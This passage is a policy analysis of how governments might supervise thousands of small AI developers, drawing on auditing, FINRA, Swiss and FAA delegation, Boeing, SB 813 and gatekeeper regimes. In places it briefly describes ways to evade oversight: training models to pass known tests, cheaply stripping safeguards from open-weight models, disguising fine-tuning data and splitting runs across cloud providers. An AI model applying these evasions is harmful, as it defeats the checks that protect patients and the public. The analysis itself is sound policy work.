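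An auditor checking the company that sells a writing assistant to forty clinics would find the missing drug warnings only if the standard tests included notes about patients taking drugs that interact badly. A general safety test would probably cover weapons and hacking, and the model would pass. A standard check therefore needs separate versions for medicine, lending, hiring and other sensitive uses, and somebody has to write and update them. New York City already requires a narrow audit of this kind for automated hiring tools.

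Fixed tests are also easy to prepare for. If developers know the questions, they can train their models to answer them and little else, just as Gujarat's auditors learned which readings looked safe. The supervisor could keep some questions secret and change them often. Yearly checks would miss many new versions. Desai reports that a new product combining a conventional security audit with a certification for AI agents includes retesting every quarter. Four automated tests a year would cost far less than four visits.

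She also warns that expensive audits would shut small firms out or leave them outside the system. At $39,000 a year, that seems likely. At $2,600, a company with forty paying customers could probably afford an audit, but a student who publishes a free model could not, and would go unaudited unless somebody else paid.

### Choosing and paying auditors for small developers

The Gujarat results support having the supervisor assign auditors, pay them from a common fund, and have someone else re-check their work. Developers could pay into the fund through a levy, as listed companies do for the PCAOB. The fee has to cover the cost of a thorough audit. Gujarat's reform paid auditors almost twice the going rate, and a supervisor that set the fee for a two-day check at $1,000 would give auditors a reason to skip most of it.

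Assigning auditors by lottery is easier for small developers than for the largest ones. Perhaps a handful of teams in the world could audit a frontier developer, so a lottery among them would make little difference, and a company will not willingly show its most valuable secrets to an auditor it doesn't know. Dozens of firms, however, could learn to run a standard check on a fine-tuned model. The supervisor could choose among them by lottery and drop any whose reports proved unreliable.

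Re-checking audits should also be cheaper for AI models than it was for pollution in Gujarat. Pollution changes from day to day, so the engineers had to re-test soon after the auditor, but a model file stays the same unless somebody alters it. An auditor could deposit a copy of the tested model, or a digital fingerprint of it, and the supervisor could repeat the tests on the same file months later. If the auditor reported that a model complied with 2% of harmful requests and a large re-test found 9%, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

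To avoid a repeat of the PIP breast implant scandal, the supervisor or a second auditor would also need to buy the product anonymously and compare its answers with those of the audited model. This matters most for deployers, whose models outsiders can't download. Purchasing records, such as bills for computing power, may also reveal training that the developer did not mention.

PCAOB inspections seem to make auditors more careful, but nobody has shown that inspecting large audit firms every year and small ones every three years works best. For AI, the supervisor should probably re-check every audit firm's work each year, because small firms are likely to serve the developers it knows least about.

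Europe's experience with medical devices is a reason to start with a small group of products. A supervisor could first require audits only for, for example, products that affect medical treatment and modified versions of the most capable open-weight models, then add other groups as auditors become available. If it set one deadline for all 5,000 developers with only 14 or even 40 qualified auditors, it would soon have to either halt harmless products or postpone the deadline. The EU postponed its deadline for medical devices, which suggests other governments would do the same.

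## Handing supervision to industry bodies and private designees

Auditors report what they find and leave decisions to someone else, but some governments delegate the decisions too. They let a private body write an industry's rules, examine its firms and expel those that break the rules, or let private individuals grant approvals that would otherwise come from an official. The industry pays for the work, and the people who do it already know the field. However, some of these private supervisors depend heavily on the firms they judge, as the examples of American brokers, Swiss portfolio managers and Boeing show.

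### FINRA and its small members

Firms that trade securities for the American public must generally join FINRA. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) lists 3,184 member firms at the end of 2025. Of these, 2,832 (89%) were small, meaning they had at most 150 registered representatives (the people licensed to deal with customers). Together, the small firms had only 9% of all representatives. The median member firm had 12 representatives, which means many of the firms FINRA supervises are about the size of a small AI company.

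FINRA gets much of its money from members' fees. It has about 4,000 staff, more than one for each member firm, though many of them monitor trading instead of examining firms. FINRA aims to examine every member at least once every four years, while the SEC examines each investment adviser about once every eleven. In 2018, FINRA began organising its examinations around firms' business models, which should help examiners recognise problems they have seen at similar firms.

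The SEC approves FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA and hears appeals against its punishments. It can also rewrite the rules, though it rarely does (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. Small firms elect three of the industry governors, so they have some say in the rules they must follow.

In 2024 FINRA expelled four firms but barred 182 people from the industry and suspended another 354, according to its *Key Statistics*, which include some cases it handled for stock exchanges. Punishing individuals makes sense when firms are too small to pay large fines, because a barred owner can't just close one brokerage and open another.

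Lesser punishments don't always keep bad brokers out. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7% of registered brokers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of brokers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found new ones in the industry within a year. Since 2022, FINRA has compared each firm's record with those of similar-sized firms. It can require the worst firms to set aside money they can't withdraw without its permission, so that some is left to pay customers if a firm fails. A supervisor of small AI developers could use the same method.

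FINRA has also missed a $7 billion fraud at one of its members. Stanford Group, a Texas brokerage, sold certificates of deposit from an offshore bank with the same owner, in a scheme that collapsed in 2009. A committee of FINRA's board found that staff had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. But the staff had doubted whether the certificates were legally securities, and so whether FINRA had authority over them. Staff at an AI body with authority only over "frontier models" could similarly doubt whether that authority covers a fine-tuned model.

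Executives at small brokers have complained for years that FINRA picks on firms that can't afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). This is hard to verify, because nine in ten members are small, so small firms would probably account for most cases even if FINRA were fair. About a third of the $75 million in fines in 2025 came from a single case against Robinhood Securities, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*.

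FINRA had 7% fewer small member firms in 2025 than in 2021, while the number of mid-sized ones rose. In *Four Insights From FINRA's 2026 Industry Snapshot*, Sokobin (2026) names regulatory costs as one likely reason, along with competition, the economics of technology and succession planning. Sokobin is FINRA's chief economist, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the burden. Still, 98 new firms joined in 2025, all of them small.

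FINRA covers only part of its industry. The SEC or the states supervise another 32,263 firms that are registered only as investment advisers, ten times as many as FINRA has members. A 2012 House bill would have made many advisers join a self-regulatory organisation, but it stalled after advisers objected to the cost. Extending a body like FINRA to thousands of firms that have never paid for one may therefore be harder than creating one for a few large companies.

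### Switzerland's private supervisors

Switzerland has built a supervision system for small firms. Many of its independent portfolio managers are businesses of a few people, and before 2020 they faced little supervision beyond checks against money laundering. Since January 2020 they have needed a licence from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. FINMA grants and withdraws the licences, but private supervisory organisations examine the firms. FINMA also licenses these organisations, and initially licensed five.

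A portfolio manager first finds an organisation willing to supervise it, then applies to FINMA for a licence. Once FINMA grants the licence, the organisation examines the manager every year, using its own staff or an audit firm. If the risk is low, the organisation can wait up to four years between examinations, and the manager reports on itself in the years between. If the organisation finds a breach, it sets a deadline for fixing it. It has to tell FINMA if the manager misses the deadline, because only FINMA can take away the licence.

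About 1,700 existing portfolio managers and trustees applied for licences by the deadline at the end of 2022. Roughly 1,500 now have them, or about 300 for each of the original five organisations. If FINMA examined all 1,500 itself every year and each examiner completed four examinations a year, it would need 375 examiners.

The firms pay for this system. A small firm probably pays around 10,000 francs (roughly $12,000) a year for supervision and audits, plus a one-off licence fee. The yearly amount is more than four times the estimated $2,600 cost of a two-day check of an AI developer.

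Most firms waited until the last year to apply, which left FINMA with a backlog. More than 2,000 firms had told FINMA in 2020 that they expected to need a licence, but several hundred closed, merged or otherwise dropped out before the deadline. Clients are probably better off without some of these firms, but others may have dropped out because they found the cost too high.

In Switzerland, a firm also chooses which of the five supervisory organisations oversees it, so a strict one may lose business to the others, much as strict auditors could in Gujarat. The Swiss system limits this risk because all five apply the same law and FINMA can punish an organisation that is too lenient. There is still little evidence on whether clients are safer.

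### Pilot examiners

The FAA often delegates to individuals. Most applicants for a pilot's licence take their flight test with a designated pilot examiner, a private person who can issue a temporary certificate on the spot. The FAA has about a thousand of these examiners. It sets the standards for the test, watches the examiners' work and can end a designation at any time. Other designees inspect aircraft or approve engineering data.

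The candidate pays the examiner, often around $1,000, and can usually choose which examiner to use. Pilots have long called an examiner who passes everybody a "Santa Claus". The FAA can spot some of these examiners by their pass rates. Most examiners also have many customers, so they don't depend on any one candidate. People more often complain that there are too few examiners, and candidates in some areas wait weeks for a test.

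### What went wrong at Boeing

Since 2009 Boeing has had a much broader delegation, called an organisation designation authorisation, which lets its own employees make findings on the FAA's behalf. Previously the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers for this work and dealt with them directly. Under the new system Boeing selected them and managed their work. By the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, about 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

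Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals didn't describe the software.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that by late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the Boeing 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded that FAA staff had known too little about MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, to assess it properly. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers did not know the details.

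A House committee found that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about problems and did not report them. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of responding employees with delegated authority said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

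A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary was more favourable, concluding in 2020 that delegation was an effective way to certify aircraft and that the FAA should keep it. This seems right, since the FAA could hardly have hired enough engineers to replace all 1,500 of Boeing's. But the arrangement made employees choose between their duty to the FAA and their employer's deadlines, and the FAA had too few experts to notice when they put the deadlines first.

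Congress kept the system but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects for this work and assign FAA advisers to them. Managers who interfere with these employees face fines. The FAA also can't delegate findings about certain critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions behind them, including how quickly pilots would respond to a failure.

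These changes did not remove the conflict of interest. In 2024 an expert panel required by Congress found that Boeing employees could still face retaliation for raising safety concerns. The FAA had taken back the final safety sign-off on individual 737 MAX aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these sign-offs, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

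The idea of a FINRA for AI went from a Lawfare article to the White House in about three months. Thomas, a law graduate and former start-up executive, made his first proposal in April 2026 in *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*. Google adopted the structure in a June white paper. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body with a board of independent technical experts and told Axios he wanted it running by the end of the year.

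A few days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for a similar body. The plan would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards, according to the version of the report in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The report said that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, that Trump had not yet seen it, and that its funding was unclear.

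The plan stalled after officials circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In mid-September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Two weeks later he signed the voluntary accord with six companies. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) says the accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

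All four proposals focus on the most capable models.

| Proposal | Whom it would cover | Government overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas | Developers that maintain a model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP; foreign developers must comply but get no vote | A new supervisor built from part of CAISI |
| Google | Frontier developers, with rules for foreign models too | A federal supervisor |
| Hassabis | Frontier developers, with rules for foreign models too | The federal government |
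| Bessent's reported plan | Developers of the most advanced models | The SEC, according to Bloomberg |

Epoch AI and Kumar and Manning forecast about 11 to 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2026. At three models per developer, that would mean four to ten developers, some of them foreign. FINRA has 2,832 small members. The AI proposals copy FINRA's structure but leave out the part that would be most useful for supervising thousands of firms.

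Under Thomas's proposal, companies that deploy open-weight models would follow rules set by the government supervisor, including a requirement to use only models from a cleared list, but they would not belong to the self-regulatory organisation. The private body, with its industry funding and highly paid experts, would therefore examine only a handful of companies, and a government agency would have to supervise the rest. That agency would have the same shortage of examiners that delegation is meant to solve.

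Small firms would still help pay for the private body. Thomas wants to fund it through a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. The charge would be small for small firms, and it would prevent any single large developer from threatening to withhold its money. But even a six-person team that rents chips for a few days to fine-tune a model for clinics would contribute without having a vote, whereas FINRA gives its small firms seats on the board.

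Thomas's design has better safeguards than a typical industry body. He first proposed giving each member firm a board seat, but now wants members to elect a smaller number of industry governors. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three, and each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, the supervisor could write one itself.

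He also suggests that "safety officers" inside AI companies might need a licence from the body before they could sign off on safety evaluations. This has some of the weaknesses of the Boeing arrangement, because the officers would work for the company whose models they approve. A licence they could take to another employer would make them somewhat more independent. The body's own examiners would still need to repeat some of their tests and check the assumptions behind the most important ones.

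### Cato's objections and the replies

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that AI needs technical oversight but argues that a single body modelled on FINRA would gradually become a government regulator. When Congress set up modern securities regulation in the 1930s, it expected stock exchanges and brokers mostly to govern themselves, with the SEC intervening only as a last resort. But self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the private bodies' rules and punishments.

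The Constitution also bars Congress from giving a private body power over firms unless public officials stay in charge of that body. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. An AI body that could block a company's main product would face similar challenges. More government review would make the body easier to defend in court but slower to act, and speed is one of the main reasons for having one.

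Cato would instead create several specialised private bodies. One for cybersecurity might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. The private bodies would set standards, test models and carry out audits, but only the government could suspend a model or exclude a company from the market. CAISI would set minimum standards for all the bodies.

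Thomas, who supports a single body, agrees that the supervisor must approve every rule, but would limit its power to edit the rules and let courts settle disputes. He thinks Congress could in theory give a government agency the same money and speed as a private body, but points out that it has never done so. He estimates that good AI engineers cost about $1 million a year, more than civil servants earn. At that price, the 650 auditors needed to examine 5,000 developers thoroughly each year would cost $650 million, so even a private body couldn't afford to examine small firms this way.

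The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that federal rulemaking is too slow for frontier AI, even though the newspaper published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries instead that any agency overseeing the private body would answer to the White House, because a Supreme Court decision in June lets the president dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies. He prefers an independent board that writes standards, as in accounting, with outside auditors checking that companies follow them. Thomas answers that the president couldn't remove the private body's board. But the supervisor in his proposal could veto new board members and reject the board's rules, so the board would be only partly protected.

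Cato is right that several bodies would be easier to defend and could hire the right specialists. Its approach also seems better for small deployers. A body with medical expertise would be much more likely to test whether a writing assistant leaves out drug warnings than one set up to look for catastrophic risks. A health regulator could oversee such a body, though Cato's own examples don't go that far. The drawback, as Cato acknowledges, is that companies might try to get assigned to the most lenient body.

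### Letting private regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed making that competition deliberate. In their "regulatory markets", the government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Every AI company must hire one but can choose which. The private regulators design their own rules and compete to reach the target cheaply. The government checks their results and takes away the licences of those that fail.

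This could suit a market with thousands of firms. One private regulator might specialise in medical software and another in hiring tools, and both would have a reason to develop cheap automated tests. In Switzerland, the competing organisations all apply the same state rules, so they have less freedom to find better methods.

The system depends on the government being able to measure results. Suppose it allows one serious medication error per million clinical notes, and a private regulator has 50 client companies that each produce 100,000 notes a year. Those five million notes would contain about five errors if the regulator just met the limit, and about ten if it was lax and let the error rate double. A regulator that just met the limit would have ten or more errors by chance in only about one year in thirty, so the government could identify a lax one within a few years, provided that clinics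 noticed and reported the errors.

The government couldn't judge private regulators by their results in preventing catastrophes. If bad supervision raised the chance of a major AI-assisted attack from 1% to 2% a year, the government might wait decades without seeing any difference. It would have to judge the regulators by their tests and procedures instead, and they would have an incentive to offer the cheapest ones that looked acceptable. Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators could cut corners to win clients, which is why they want the government to supervise them. Regulatory markets therefore seem more promising for common product faults than for rare disasters.

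### California's SB 813

California considered a voluntary version of this idea. The first draft of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Developers could have paid for certification to gain a defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) identified serious problems with this draft. Each organisation would have written its own plan, which the attorney general could not modify, and would have audited its own independence. Fathom, the group sponsoring the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify. The state's Chamber of Commerce and an association of consumer lawyers opposed the bill.

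The legal protection would also have been worth less to small companies, because an injured patient can't recover much from a firm with $300,000. It might still have helped them win customers or get insurance. But a weak certifier could have left patients without compensation from larger firms that had the money to pay.

The earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators first weakened the protection to a presumption that certified developers had taken reasonable care. They later removed the protection entirely, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final law on 9 September 2026. It requires a state agency to develop criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed one of the law's standards counts as relevant evidence but isn't conclusive.

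GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) says that no AI company has to hire one of these organisations. The organisations can charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. This leaves most of the usual conflict of interest in place. The state can suspend or remove an organisation that has conflicts of interest or misrepresents its findings, but the law doesn't require random assignment or routine re-checks.

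Newsom also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which requires a state register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, warned that they would add to a patchwork of standards.

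Neither the first draft nor the final law required companies to hire a private regulator, and without the legal protection they have much less reason to hire one. Small developers may still seek an assessment if their customers or insurers demand it. But a company has little reason to pay for one if its customers don't ask, perhaps because they don't know that fine-tuning can make a model less safe.

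## Supervising the few companies that the many depend on

Small developers can ignore a voluntary scheme, but most need a model to start from, a website to publish on or chips to train with, and larger companies supply all three. A supervisor can examine these suppliers, known as gatekeepers, and require them to check their customers and turn away those that fail. Unlike an auditor, which can only report on a firm, a gatekeeper can stop it by withholding something it needs. But gatekeepers make money from the customers they are supposed to check, and may know little about what those customers do.

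### Britain's appointed representatives

Britain has overseen small financial firms this way since 1986. A firm normally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to sell insurance, arrange mortgages or advise on investments. It is exempt if an authorised firm, called its principal, accepts responsibility in writing for its regulated work. The small firm is then the principal's "appointed representative". Some representatives, called introducers, only pass customers to the principal and distribute advertising.

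At the end of September 2026, 2,380 principals were responsible for 33,311 representatives, including 12,878 introducers, according to Professional Adviser's *AR numbers fall despite generating £13bn in regulated revenue* (2026). That is about 14 representatives per principal. Representatives earned around £13.1 billion from regulated business in 2025 (FCA's *Appointed representatives data*), or roughly £390,000 each. A supervisor that completes 400 examinations a year would need 83 years to examine every representative once, but six years to examine every principal.

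The saving is real, but it has come with some harm to customers. The FCA's *Improvements to the Appointed Representatives regime* (2022) reports that principals and their representatives accounted for 61% of the £1.1 billion in claims on the industry's compensation scheme between 2018 and mid-2019. That share alone proves little, since principals do a lot of the industry's business. But the FCA also found that principals generated more complaints and supervisory cases per pound of revenue than other authorised firms in every sector it looked at, on average 50% to 400% more.

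The FCA attributes much of the harm to principals that failed to check firms properly before appointing them or to monitor them closely enough afterwards. Some principals sell "regulatory hosting", lending their authorisation to other firms for a fee. A host that checks firms strictly may lose that fee, much as a strict auditor may lose a client. In 2021, after the collapse of the finance company Greensill Capital, part of which had operated as an appointed representative, a committee of MPs recommended that the FCA and the Treasury consider limiting the scheme.

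### What changed after 2022

New FCA rules took effect in December 2022. A principal must now:

- tell the FCA about a new representative 30 days before the appointment starts
- review each representative's business, activities and senior managers every year
- have enough staff and adequate systems to oversee its representatives, and keep an eye on how fast they grow
- report each representative's revenue and complaints every year
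- have its board approve a yearly assessment of how well it is meeting these duties
- tell the FCA if it offers regulatory hosting

Principals also pay a fee for each representative, which helps fund the FCA's work on the scheme. Before the rules took effect, the FCA surveyed about 1,500 principals and chose more than 60 for closer review. A supervisor of AI gatekeepers could also start with a survey, which costs far less than an examination.

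The FCA has since published the number of complaints per £1 million of regulated revenue, which allows a rough check on whether the rules worked.

| Type of firm | Principals, 2021 | Other firms, 2021 | Principals, 2024 | Other firms, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General insurance intermediaries | 118.2 | 56.1 | 55.2 | 68.0 |
| Mortgage intermediaries | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Advisers and intermediaries | 3.5 | 2.6 | 7.9 | 1.4 |

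Principals in insurance improved a lot and those in mortgages a little, but those in advice went from somewhat worse than other firms to more than five times worse. The FCA thinks a likely reason is a rise in complaints about ongoing advice services, so the decline may have more to do with that one product than with the rules. The improvements came mainly from principals with higher revenues. Among insurance intermediaries with revenue below £200,000, principals had 864 complaints per £1 million in 2024, compared with 45 at other firms. The principals' figure varies widely from year to year (it was 77 in 2022), but small principals did worse than other small firms in all three groups in 2024. A small gatekeeper probably can't afford the staff to supervise other firms.

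The number of representatives fell from about 43,000 in 2020 to 35,000 in 2023. Financial Reporter's *Number of AR firms drops 19% following new FCA rules* links the fall to the rules, but most of it came before them, as the FCA counted only about 37,000 representatives in August 2022. The FCA's own interventions had a clearer effect, leading principals to drop 153 full representatives and 618 introducers between July 2022 and March 2023.

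Any authorised firm can still become a principal without further approval, which is a basic weakness. In February 2026 the British government proposed that principals should need specific permission from the FCA, which could refuse, restrict or withdraw it (HM Treasury, *The Appointed Representatives Regime*, 2026). Existing principals would receive the permission automatically, so the FCA would have to find the bad ones among them later. The proposal would also let customers take a complaint about a representative to the financial ombudsman when the principal is not responsible for the problem. In April the Treasury was still reviewing responses, according to Buzzacott's *HM Treasury consultation launched as Appointed Representatives regime is under review* (2026).

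Forty years is a long time to go without checking whether gatekeepers are fit for the job. An AI supervisor would have far fewer gatekeepers to approve, so it could reasonably examine each one before relying on it.

### Checking who buys bomb ingredients

European sellers of chemicals have a narrower duty than a principal, which takes responsibility for nearly everything its representatives do in its name. Some ordinary products, such as certain fertilisers, contain substances that people can use to make explosives. EU law bars members of the public from buying the most dangerous of these without a licence. Businesses can buy them, but the seller must check who the customer is, what trade it is in and what it wants the chemical for. Williams and colleagues, who suggest the rule as a model for AI, note that sellers must also report suspicious transactions and unusually large purchases. They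 have 24 hours to do so. Online marketplaces must look out for suspicious sales too, even though they only connect buyers and sellers.

A seller does not need to know how bombs are made to notice that a hairdresser has ordered a tonne of fertiliser, but a more careful buyer is harder to catch. Anders Breivik set up a farming company in Norway in 2009. In 2011, before the EU had any such rule, he bought several tonnes of fertiliser and used some of it in the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo. Even if the seller had checked his trade, it would have found a farm.

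Checks on customers are less useful for downloadable AI models than for chemicals, because a downloaded model can be copied. Suppose 1,000 people with bad intentions try to buy a chemical and checks stop 99% of them. Ten people get some, and each has only one batch. If the same checks guard the download of an open-weight model, ten people get the file, and any one of them can post it for the other 990. Checks are more promising where the supplier provides a continuing service, such as access to a closed model or to computing power, because the supplier can cut a customer off later.

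### Who the gatekeepers of AI are

In AI, three kinds of company are in a position to check large numbers of small developers: upstream developers, model hosts, and cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the chips. (App stores can also block products, but only those sold as apps.)

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
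| Upstream developer that sells access | The customer's account, requests and fine-tuning data | A request, a fine-tuning job or the whole account | Harmful work that looks ordinary |
| Upstream developer that publishes weights | Its own test results before release | The release | Nearly everything people do with the model afterwards |
| Model host | Uploaded files and descriptions, the uploader's account, download counts | New downloads from its own site | Private models and copies kept elsewhere |
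| Cloud provider | Who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long | Access to its chips | Usually, what the chips are computing |

The six-person company with the forty clinics probably deals with two of these gatekeepers, since it downloaded its model from a host and rented chips from a cloud provider. Neither would notice that the company's notes leave out a drug warning. A British principal has to review what each of its representatives does, but a host with millions of users could hardly do the same. The gatekeepers could still help a supervisor find the company. For example, a cloud provider could ask customers who rent AI chips whether they are fine-tuning a model for medical use, and tell those who say yes that they have to register.

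### Duties on upstream developers

Williams and colleagues argue that laws on upstream developers should include duties to reduce the risks from later modifications. The upstream developer could have to:

- test whether fine-tuning could make its model dangerous
- vet customers before allowing large modifications
- watch what customers fine-tune on, and cut off those who use, say, data on biological weapons
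- block or double-check fine-tuning that uses more than a set amount of compute, such as 10% of the original training compute
- state which modifications its licence forbids, and enforce the licence
- give fine-tuners the information they need to test their own versions

Their case rests partly on convenience. Upstream developers are few and well funded, and many say they already do some of these things, such as monitoring for breaches of their terms. A legal duty would require the others to do the same, without the supervisor having to oversee thousands of small firms. Fine-tuners might also find one standard set of restrictions easier to follow than a different set from each developer.

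They also propose that developers leave a safety margin, or "buffer", for later improvements. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on a test of hacking skill, and the developer finds that fine-tuning typically raises scores by as much as 15 points. A model that scores 60 would still be below the limit after fine-tuning, but one that scores 70 might not be, so the developer would need stronger precautions before letting customers modify it. The calculation relies on the developer's guess about what improvements other people will find.

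Williams and colleagues also describe drawbacks. If the law covers only upstream developers, officials may have no power over a fine-tuner who makes a model more dangerous. A developer could exploit this by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the developer is not allowed to do itself, although the law could hold whoever controls the money responsible. Customers may also disguise harmful training data well enough to pass the developer's checks.

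The larger problem is that most of these duties are impractical for open-weight models. The developer can't monitor fine-tuning on other people's computers, or cut off users by closing their accounts, because they don't need accounts. A licence can forbid people to remove safeguards, but to enforce it the developer has to find the offender and go to court. The duties that remain practical mostly apply before release. The developer can try to strip the safeguards from its own model, measure how dangerous the result is, and then decide whether to publish. This is probably the most valuable duty on the list for open-weight models, because after publication nobody controls all the copies. It would not cover models that foreign developers have already published, or make fine-tuners more careful.

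### Cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) makes the case for using cloud providers to secure AI systems, keep records that officials can use, verify what customers are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that only a few providers can supply them. Providers already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. They can often recognise a large training run from these records without reading the customer's files.

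This works well for very large training runs. At the chip speed and rental price used in the earlier fine-tuning example, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs around $174 million. Even with 20,000 chips, it lasts nearly five months. No provider could overlook a run of this size, though a customer might split the work among several providers so that each sees only part of it.

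Fine-tuning is much harder to spot. Stripping the safeguards from a Llama model once cost $200, which buys 80 chip-hours, or eight chips for ten hours. On the bill, this looks the same as a student project or a batch of product photos. If providers had to report every job of that size, they would report most of their customers, and the supervisor would receive more reports than it had time to read.

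Cloud providers could inspect what customers run, but many businesses use the cloud on the understanding that nobody does. So providers are mainly useful for investigating fine-tuners after something has gone wrong. If a supervisor already suspects a developer, the provider's billing records can show who paid and when, and the provider can end the service.

### Removed safeguards, counted

Model hosts can see more, because fine-tuners upload the finished file to them. The best evidence of what they would find is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a September study by the AI security company 10a Labs. It counts models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, from January 2024 to early March 2026.

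10a Labs found 3,471 such originals from at least 1,055 producers, 61% of whom had published only one. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 per original. These are mostly compressed versions that run on ordinary computers. Mostly different people make the copies, and only 24% of the originals' producers also repackage. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and the largest alone made 2,905.

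The counts are approximate. An AI model sorted the files in a single pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand for errors. 10a Labs did not count models on other hosts or in private use. The counts also don't measure danger. About 41% of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so they are small and fairly weak by current standards. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious and judged that the rest could serve good or bad purposes.

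Supervision is easier when so much passes through so few accounts. Examining 1,055 producers at 400 a year would take more than two and a half years, and most of them would have nothing further to publish. Asking one host to review three accounts would cover over 4,200 copies and could take a few weeks. 10a Labs also says that action against a few repackagers would affect more of the supply than similar action against producers.

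But the copying also makes models hard to remove. If the host deletes an original, the copies remain under other people's accounts, often in different file formats and sometimes on different sites. Automatic matching won't reliably find them, because compression changes the file and therefore its digital fingerprint. If the host has an 80% chance of finding each of an original and two copies, its chance of finding all three is 0.8^3, or about 51%.

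Closing the three largest accounts would leave about 3,950 copies, still more than one per original on average. The data included at least 1,011 repackagers, and others could take over the work because much of it is automated. The second-largest account, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs reports that copies of the account's models persist elsewhere, but it didn't track individual models before and after the removal, so nobody knows how much harder they became to find.

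Removal probably still does some good, because many people use whatever is easiest to download. 10a Labs found that new software projects followed the supply of convenient copies more closely than the number of originals. A host that removes the convenient copies will deter casual users more than determined ones.

Hosts could also do more when someone uploads a model. EU food law requires businesses to know who supplied each product and which business they sold it to, so that officials can trace a contaminated ingredient in both directions. A host could similarly refuse a modified model unless the uploader names the model it came from, and could run a short safety test on the file. The supervisor could check the host by uploading harmless test models with false labels and counting how many are accepted.

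### Too much checking

A gatekeeper that has to watch its customers will collect a lot of information about them. Williams and colleagues warn that upstream developers might have to store chat logs for long periods to prove they are complying. If the company with the forty clinics used a closed model, those logs could contain the medical histories of thousands of patients. The supervisor could limit this by letting gatekeepers keep only flagged exchanges, but it would then miss harm that nobody knew how to flag.

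Gatekeepers also have reason to refuse harmless customers. A gatekeeper that cares only about money will turn a customer away if

p × F > r

where p is the chance that the customer causes trouble, F is the penalty the gatekeeper would then face and r is what it earns from the customer. Suppose a small fine-tuner pays a cloud provider $2,000 a year, and the penalty for serving a dangerous customer is $10 million. The provider should then drop anyone with more than a one-in-5,000 chance of being dangerous. A host that earns nothing from a free account has even less reason to take a risk.

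Banks have behaved like this under anti-money-laundering rules. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of about 250 money-transfer firms, including one that many Somali families depended on. Something similar has already happened in AI. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that the export controls on Anthropic in June 2026 covered only foreign users. But Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the two affected models for all its customers.

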